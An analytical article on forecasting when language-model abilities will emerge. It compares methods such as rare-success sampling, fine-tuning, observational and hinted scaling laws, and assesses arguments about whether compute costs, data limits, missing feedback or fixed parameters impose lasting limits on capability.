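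## Predicting an ability before it appears

The 2021 forecast that competition mathematics would take 10³⁵ parameters extrapolated from scores between 3% and 7%. Scores of zero are even harder to extrapolate, because two models can both score zero when one is a hundred times more likely to succeed. Researchers have distinguished such models by sampling many more attempts, training the models briefly on the task, using their scores on other benchmarks, and giving them part of the solution.

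### Counting rare successes

Suppose that a test has 100 equally hard questions and that each model gets one attempt at each. In this invented example, the success rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 as compute grows a hundredfold:

| Relative training compute | Success rate per attempt | −ln(success rate) | Expected score out of 100 | Chance of scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 9.21 | 0.01 | 99% |
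| 10 | 0.15% | 6.51 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.61 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10% | 2.30 | 10 | Almost none |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 32% | 1.15 | 32 | Almost none |

The first three models would probably score 0, 0 and about 1, which looks like no progress. A researcher who keeps sampling until each model succeeds would see a clear trend, but would need about 10,000 attempts per question for the first model and 100 for the third. The third column halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, and the last two rows assume this continues.

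OpenAI used a formula of this kind to forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average of −ln(success rate) fell roughly as a power of compute. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its forecasts before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most others were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

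The method needs problems that even the small models solve occasionally, so it works least well on the hardest problems, where a forecast would be most useful.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, published a similar method in more detail:

1. Sample answers to a question until one or two are correct, giving up after about 100,000 attempts.
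2. Divide the number of correct answers by the number of attempts to estimate the success rate.
3. For each question, fit the curve success rate = e^(−c/N^α) to models of different sizes, where N is the number of parameters.
4. Read off each question's predicted rate for a larger model and average them.

For questions that the small models almost never solved, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer. They fitted the curves to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the scores of one with 2.4 billion:

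| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs, first series of models | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Python programs, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual value, but the last was 19% too high. All four also extrapolated only a short way, since the target model took about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

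In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such forecasts can extrapolate, using Pythia models on school mathematics problems. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. They also tried a measure that takes less compute, the probability that a model gives to a worked reference solution. The fitted constants for this measure stayed stable even when the fit used models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts were about as accurate as those from compute.

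### Fine-tuning small models first

Fine-tuning a model on a task can reveal progress that prompting alone does not. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move the starting point further. Like Du and colleagues, they assume that the ability appears once the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E. After that, the score rises in a straight line:

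score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Here B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. To forecast when an ability will appear without fine-tuning, they work backwards:

1. Fine-tune several snapshots of a small model on different amounts of task data.
2. Fit a formula for how the threshold depends on the number of examples D: E = k × (ln D)^α + C.
3. Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, and calculate E.

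They fitted the formula to snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later snapshots to measure how early a forecast could succeed. In the earliest successful forecast on MMLU, the first model to show the ability used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

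A tolerance of 0.1 is fairly wide for predictions made such a short way ahead. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from 1.9 to 1.8 takes about three times the compute.

Snell and colleagues also used their method to make a forecast that they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept the same training data.

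Fine-tuning may work less well as a forecasting method for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning helps a model learn a new ability faster or brings out one it already has. A forecast can succeed in either case, but how to interpret a failure depends on which is true.

### Using scores on other benchmarks

Researchers can also base predictions on the hundreds of models that other people have trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models on eight common benchmarks. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, which roughly measures general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming.

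Within each family of models, these three numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. Some families get more ability than others from the same compute, but the method predicts the same score on a new task for any two models with the same three numbers. It uses the same S-shaped curve for every family to convert the numbers into that score, so weak models from many families can contribute to one forecast.

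Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They accurately forecast several abilities that earlier work had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They also published their formulas in advance, and the forecasts stayed accurate for later models such as Llama 3.1 405B. In another test, they used weaker models to forecast GPT-4's scores on agent tasks.

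The GPT-4 result is only a partial prediction, because the calculation used GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. It shows that agent scores track those benchmark scores, which is useful when agent tests are expensive. To predict what a model will do before training it, a developer would also need to forecast the benchmark scores from compute.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, address that second problem by estimating what score a model can reach with a given pretraining budget. For each benchmark, they used thousands of finished models to draw a curve that about 98% of models should score below. At 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the curves are at 83% for a test of following instructions, 54% for the hardest competition problems in MATH and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

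The curves were then checked against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a fairly easy test, since even a flat line that didn't vary with compute missed the 98% target by only 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curves.

### Giving away part of the solution

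A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to finish a solution that someone else has started. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation:** the prompt contains the first part of a worked solution.
- **Masking:** the prompt contains the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- **Mixing:** a stronger model, which can see the solution, influences the choice of each token.

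Suppose a small model gets 10% of problems right when given 60% of each solution. A model with ten times the compute matches that score when given 40%, and one with a hundred times the compute matches it when given 20%. If the trend continues, a model with a thousand times the compute will get 10% right with no hint, even though all three existing models might score near zero without one.

The forecast combines compute and hints in a single formula:

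score = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

C is the logarithm of compute or of model size, H is the strength of the hint, and the other symbols are fitted constants. A separate constant sets a minimum score. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every hint level, then set H to zero to forecast a larger model's score without a hint.

They tested this on Delphi, a family of base models, and on several families of finished models. Across school mathematics, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions), hints cut the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the most impressive case, they used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the school mathematics score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a curve fitted to ordinary scores was 13 points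 too low.

That result used the mixing method and several training runs at most compute levels. The average error across nine forecasts of this kind was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 with only one run at each level. Chance differences between runs therefore matter here too. The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

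Hints also help compare weak models. One hinted attempt per problem ranked nearly equal models about as accurately as five ordinary attempts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that models can also be ranked without sampling, from how they process expert solutions. But when van Adrichem and colleagues ranked their nearly equal models by loss on the reference solutions, the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam was slightly less accurate than chance.

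### Why forecasts fail

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. If the other three options get 20% each, it answers correctly, but if one of them gets the remaining 60%, it answers wrongly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect on a set of school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute. When they compared that answer's probability with those of the other options, the share of questions with a strong correlation fell to about 40%, and converting the result into right or wrong lowered it again. A smoother metric, the Brier score, did not restore the correlation.

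Sampling more attempts doesn't solve this problem for four-option questions, because a model that guesses already succeeds a quarter of the time, and small improvements over that are hard to distinguish from random variation.

Some abilities also improve faster than the formulas allow. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns in the prompt, and on five of them progress sped up as models grew. They suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, and that the better one takes over in larger models. A curve fitted to smaller models would then follow the weaker mechanism and underestimate how well larger models perform. They fitted this explanation to existing results, so it is still a hypothesis.

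Trends can also reverse, as they did on many of the inverse-scaling tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did well on one of these, hindsight neglect.

The most serious problem is that training methods change, which can make a forecast based on older models far too low. In Zhang and colleagues' data from 2022 to 2026, the estimated score that a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Reward training spread during those years and probably caused much of the gain in mathematics, though the study did not isolate its effect.

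### What a flat curve says about a limit

If performance stays flat under these methods, models trained in the same way probably won't gain the ability soon. This result is more informative than an ordinary score of zero, but it is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

A model that fails all of 100,000 attempts at a question very probably has a success rate below 1 in 33,000. On three of Hu and colleagues' eight tasks, one or two of the smallest models failed all of that many attempts, but larger models in the same series, with at most 2.4 billion parameters, had measurable success rates.

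Even when small models fail with a large hint, larger models may still succeed without one. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved at most 12% of the school mathematics problems, even when the prompt contained the whole worked solution except the final answer. The model trained with 10²³ FLOP solved more than twice that share without a hint.

A curve may also look flat because the models are too similar. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions in one group of models, but did find one in another group that covered a wider range of losses. If fine-tuning can predict abilities only in models with up to about four times the compute, as Snell and colleagues found, a flat result is weak evidence about a model with a hundred times the compute.

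Researchers have mostly tested these methods on abilities that did appear, so there is little evidence on how often the methods would forecast an ability that never does. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, excluded any family in which every model scored zero from their main results. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is an exception. Its method forecasts when an ability will appear during a training run, and its tests include 18 runs in which the researchers deliberately blocked the ability by removing data or changing the network. The method gave no false alarms on those runs, and its forecast intervals were right for all ten new runs of a previously unseen model. With only 18 blocked runs, though, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 15%.

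## Arguments that some limits will outlast scaling

Performance that stays flat as models scale is weak evidence of a lasting limit. Arguments based on how developers build and use models are stronger, and the simplest of these is about money.

### The price of a lower loss

If the removable loss follows a power law, falling in proportion to C^−κ, where C is compute, each halving of it takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute. For κ = 0.05, the exponent in the 2020 scaling law, that is 2²⁰, or about a million times as much. Toby Ord does this calculation in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) and remarks that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew so fast.

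The answer depends heavily on the exponent. The 2020 law has no floor, so its 0.05 describes the total loss. In the Chinchilla law, the removable part falls with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), or about 0.154, when a developer splits compute optimally:

| Fall in removable loss | Extra compute if κ is 0.05 | Extra compute if κ is 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 1 million times | 91 times |
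| 75% | 1.1 trillion times | 8,300 times |

Ord is right that the Chinchilla results make the outlook worse for total loss, which no amount of spending could halve if the floor is real. But the Chinchilla law is far more encouraging about the loss above the floor, which is the only part that spending can reduce.

Efficiency also improves. Ord cites estimates that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed to about a third each year. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by about 12 a year, giving a 91-fold increase in less than two years and a millionfold increase in 5.6 years.

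His objection is that better algorithms lower the constant in the formula but don't change the exponent, so the next halving is just as hard. This is right, but if the constant shrank threefold every year, that would provide the millionfold gain in about 13 years without any more chips. The argument depends on how long the efficiency gains last, and the companies' loss curves for 2026 show no slowdown. Growth in spending is more likely to slow. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a July 2026 interview, explains that some of the early growth came from switching existing chip capacity to AI, which can't go on indefinitely.

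Ord also grants that the benefits of scaling may grow much faster than the loss falls. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and companies still thought the next step was worth paying for.

### The price of reward training

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, suggests that reward training needs even more compute to improve a model. It starts from OpenAI's launch charts for o1, which plot the model's AIME score against the compute used for answering questions and for reward training. Using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reward training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reward training. The curve for o3 is similar, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

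Some researchers have estimated that using 1,000 times as much compute to answer a question improves a model's performance about as much as using 100 times as much compute for pretraining, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute to produce the same improvement, it would need six instead of three, or a million times as much compute.

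The first gains were nevertheless cheap, because companies had spent so little on reward training to begin with. Suppose that pretraining costs 100 units:

| Spending on reward training | Total training bill | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI put Grok 4 at about the third row in July 2025. Ord expected the other leading companies to reach that level soon, and thought cheap gains would end after one more tenfold increase.

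Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions against concluding this much from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. The slope also depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though at a much smaller scale. The cost of achieving any given result also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten per year, but notes that small models trained to imitate large ones may look better on benchmarks than they are.

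Progress did not stall in the following year, which counts against the forecast. It is only weak evidence against the underlying estimate, because pretraining loss fell quickly in the same period. The models could have improved for other reasons even if reward training is as inefficient as Ord says.

Companies can also spend more compute on answering. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some models now keep improving when given far more compute than they used on any single task in training. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more doubtful about running many agents in parallel. He finds that extra agents mostly increase speed, and that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. OpenAI's swarm of 10,000 agents did solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but nobody has published how far 100 agents would have got.

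### Tasks that nobody can replay

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that reward training works and asks where it can be used. His argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, has four steps:

1. Models need vastly more practice than people do, by his rough figure a million times as much.
2. A checkable result is therefore not enough. Thousands of copies must also be able to attempt the task from the same starting point, which he calls being "grindable".
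3. Many valuable jobs have no reset button. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision won it, and a business may take years to succeed or fail.
4. Practice on replayable tasks may not carry over to these jobs.

Patel's main evidence is that models have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites. It is easy to check whether an order went through, yet models have improved more slowly at this than at programming. A thousand agents can each practise on their own copy of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel concedes that there may be other causes, such as a shortage of good image data in pretraining. He also expects models to build realistic copies of websites to practise on, so this particular failure may not last long.

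Ord thinks recent leaps are concentrated in tasks with automatic checks, and that there is little theory of how a system would become superhuman at anything else. In his example, an AI that learned to run a café by trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. If he is right, skills without automatic checks should lag behind. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that METR and many others have found that the density of feedback is the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. According to Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, names unverifiable tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, as his main remaining doubt.

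Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes the opposite view, stating that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones, has so far followed the same curve. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

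These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Claude models were the judges and Anthropic had picked moments where the human's choice left room for improvement. The work was also mostly software and AI research, where feedback is plentiful. The results suggest that skill carries over from tidy programming tasks to messy ones, but they are little evidence that it would carry over to something as different as running a café.

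Some evidence comes from outside the company. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one hard-to-verify research task to 12 models from a three-year period. The models improved steadily, although grading their attempts only as useful or useless would have hidden the improvement. The earliest attempts were so bad that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so a task can look uncheckable partly because models are still poor at it. However, this was a single task. Beren Millidge, technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, says in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that reward training already generalises in practice, but he thinks a persistent gap between training environments and the real world is the most likely technical reason for AI to disappoint.

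Developers can also reduce the need for automatic checks. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* extends reward training to long answers, such as mathematical proofs, that no simple rule can mark. Its method favours chains of thought that make a known good answer more probable. Someone must still have written that answer, so the method can't be used on questions whose answers aren't yet known, such as who will win next year's election.

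There is good evidence that feedback drives progress. Whether a lack of feedback sets a lasting limit depends on how well abilities learned from feedback transfer to long, unrepeatable jobs, and nobody has tested this well enough to know.

### The supply of text

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. New writing won't change these estimates much because, as Ord points out, a year's books and papers add little to everything that came before.

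The Chinchilla formula puts the loss from limited data at 0.084 for Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and at 0.036 for a model trained on the full supply of 300 trillion. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and that later passes add less and less. Their formula implies that even endless repetition is worth only about 16 times the original text. For the full supply, that would lower the loss from limited data to 0.017. These numbers are extrapolated a long way from small experiments, but they suggest that running out of text would end one source of improvement gradually.

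Sutton calls synthetic text, the usual answer to a shortage of training text, "a big mistake". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he argues that any program that generates data describes a tiny world compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student, adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. He argues that nobody could generate the right data for a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, without first working out how it should fly. When the interviewer brought up self-driving cars that learn mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator.

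This argument is convincing for drones but much less so for mathematics, where an automatic check can pick out correct solutions. Ring-Zero improved after imitating its own correct solutions, which no person had to judge. The shortage of text therefore matters most where automatic checks are also missing, so it is more a part of Patel's argument than a separate barrier.

### Models that stop learning

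Sutton's main objection, which would hold even with unlimited text, is that a language model's parameters never change while people are using it. He argues that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton finds it absurd to expect expertise from something that no longer learns. He has a stake in the matter, since he and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually.

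Sutton also objects that language models learn what people would say instead of what would happen. Patel replies in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation can be a starting point. The Go program AlphaGo began with human games, and although AlphaZero played better without them, both were far above human level. Language models likewise needed human text before reward training could take them to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

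The part about fixed parameters is harder to answer. Models do learn within a session. On ARC-AGI-3, they work out the rules of unfamiliar games with no change to their parameters. But keeping what they learn this way takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters stores 320 kilobytes for every token of context. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. The model also loses this memory when the session ends unless software saves it.

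One way to keep the lessons is on-policy self-distillation:

1. A model works through a long session and fills its context with experience.
2. A copy without that context attempts the same work.
3. Training moves the copy's probability for each token towards the probability that the experienced model would give.

Self-distillation needs no automatic check and provides a signal at every token instead of one per attempt, but so far it seems to damage the model. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, says that both self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning make a model forget general abilities after a few hundred small updates, as 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Reward training causes less forgetting but teaches less. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with methods he has worked on, though Oak Lab's trillion-parameter learner is still a plan.

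Models can already learn after release when millions of users need the same thing. The coding tool Cursor updates one of its models from more than 400 million requests a day, all of which train it to predict which edits people will accept. Learning the habits of a single office from a few months of work remains unsolved. Sutton has identified a real weakness of today's products, but it isn't inherent to language models, because one that updated its parameters safely would overcome it.

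### Facts that follow no pattern

Some errors have a mathematical explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a base model makes false statements. Their idea is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because anyone with a good generator could use it as a test, by calling a statement true if the generator gives it a high enough probability. Leaving out some correction terms, the result is:

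share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged as true or false

The test uses equal numbers of true and false statements. If nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, a judge is wrong half the time, and the generator must be wrong nearly always.

A larger model can't infer facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, if they are missing from its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how often the next fact will be one that never appeared. More text supplies some of the missing birthdays, but it also mentions more obscure people.

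The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, which pretraining encourages, and that false answers greatly outnumber true ones. The bound no longer holds if a model declines to answer, since "I don't know" doesn't count as an error. For example, a program that looked up birthdays in a fixed list and declined every other question would never be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues attribute finished models' continued guessing to how they are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost three points, an answer with probability p of being right would have an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 75%.

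OpenAI reported that on short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers than the older one, but only about a third as many wrong answers.

### Ideas that nobody has written down

The most sweeping claim is that models can't go beyond their training data at all. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) places a task out of reach if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data (roughly the region between known examples), needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or needs information from after the training data ends.

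One study compared measurements from a real short circuit, in which diodes limit the voltage, with measurements generated by scripts that a language model wrote. Real voltage and current readings each contain noise, so they deviated from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms. The generated readings deviated by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, presumably because the script calculated one quantity from the others. Even when given the full experimental procedure, the model produced only voltages below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' nonlinear effect doesn't appear.

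Missing that effect was a mistake in physics. Apart from that, the experiment mostly shows that a model can't report measurements nobody took, and a physicist couldn't guess a particular sensor's noise either. A single circuit is also weak evidence for a claim about all such models. The convex-hull condition is a poor test of novelty. Randall Balestriero and colleagues showed in 2021 that in data with many dimensions almost every new example falls outside the hull, so models would be beyond this horizon most of the time, including when they succeed.

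Mathematical results from 2026 refute the general claim. Models had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis or solution to the Navier–Stokes problem to copy. Ord agrees that AI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture was impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. A definition of recombination broad enough to cover all these results would also cover most of what mathematicians do.

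Ord has a narrower doubt that is harder to dismiss. He thinks current models haven't shown that they can choose which questions matter or invent a whole subject, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. That ability differs from solving these problems, which people had already posed and whose proofs can be checked. Early results from an Epoch AI test of innovation also support his doubt. Owen (2026) answers "No" to the question in his title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Anthropic suggests that AI may fail at research taste for a time and then learn it, as happened with explaining jokes. Both positions fit the evidence so far.

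### The kind of limit each argument would establish

Only the argument about false statements applies to every system, and it leaves open a way to avoid the limit. Each of the others concerns a particular budget, type of training or design, which developers could change to overcome the limit.

| Argument | Limit it would establish | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower loss costs too much | Budget: a larger model would work, but nobody could afford it | Whether the compute needed to reach a fixed loss keeps falling once spending levels off |
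| Reward training costs too much | Budget, for one stage of training | Scores from one base model given 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much reward training |
| Many tasks can't be replayed | Training goal, unless skills transfer | Whether models trained only on replayable tasks get better at running real shops as fast as they get better at programming |
| Human text will run out | Data, mainly for skills without automatic checks | Two large runs with equal compute, one on new human text and one on repeated and synthetic text |
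| Models stop learning after release | Design: parameters that stay fixed in use | Six months in the same job for a fixed model with notes and a long context, and for one that updates its parameters |
| Some facts follow no pattern | Missing information, for any system that must always answer | The theorem needs no test, but error rates on rarely mentioned facts would show whether models decline when unsure |
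| Models can't produce anything new | Design, in the general form that the 2026 proofs refute; training goal, in Ord's narrower form | Whether a model trained only on text from before 1900 could arrive at relativity |
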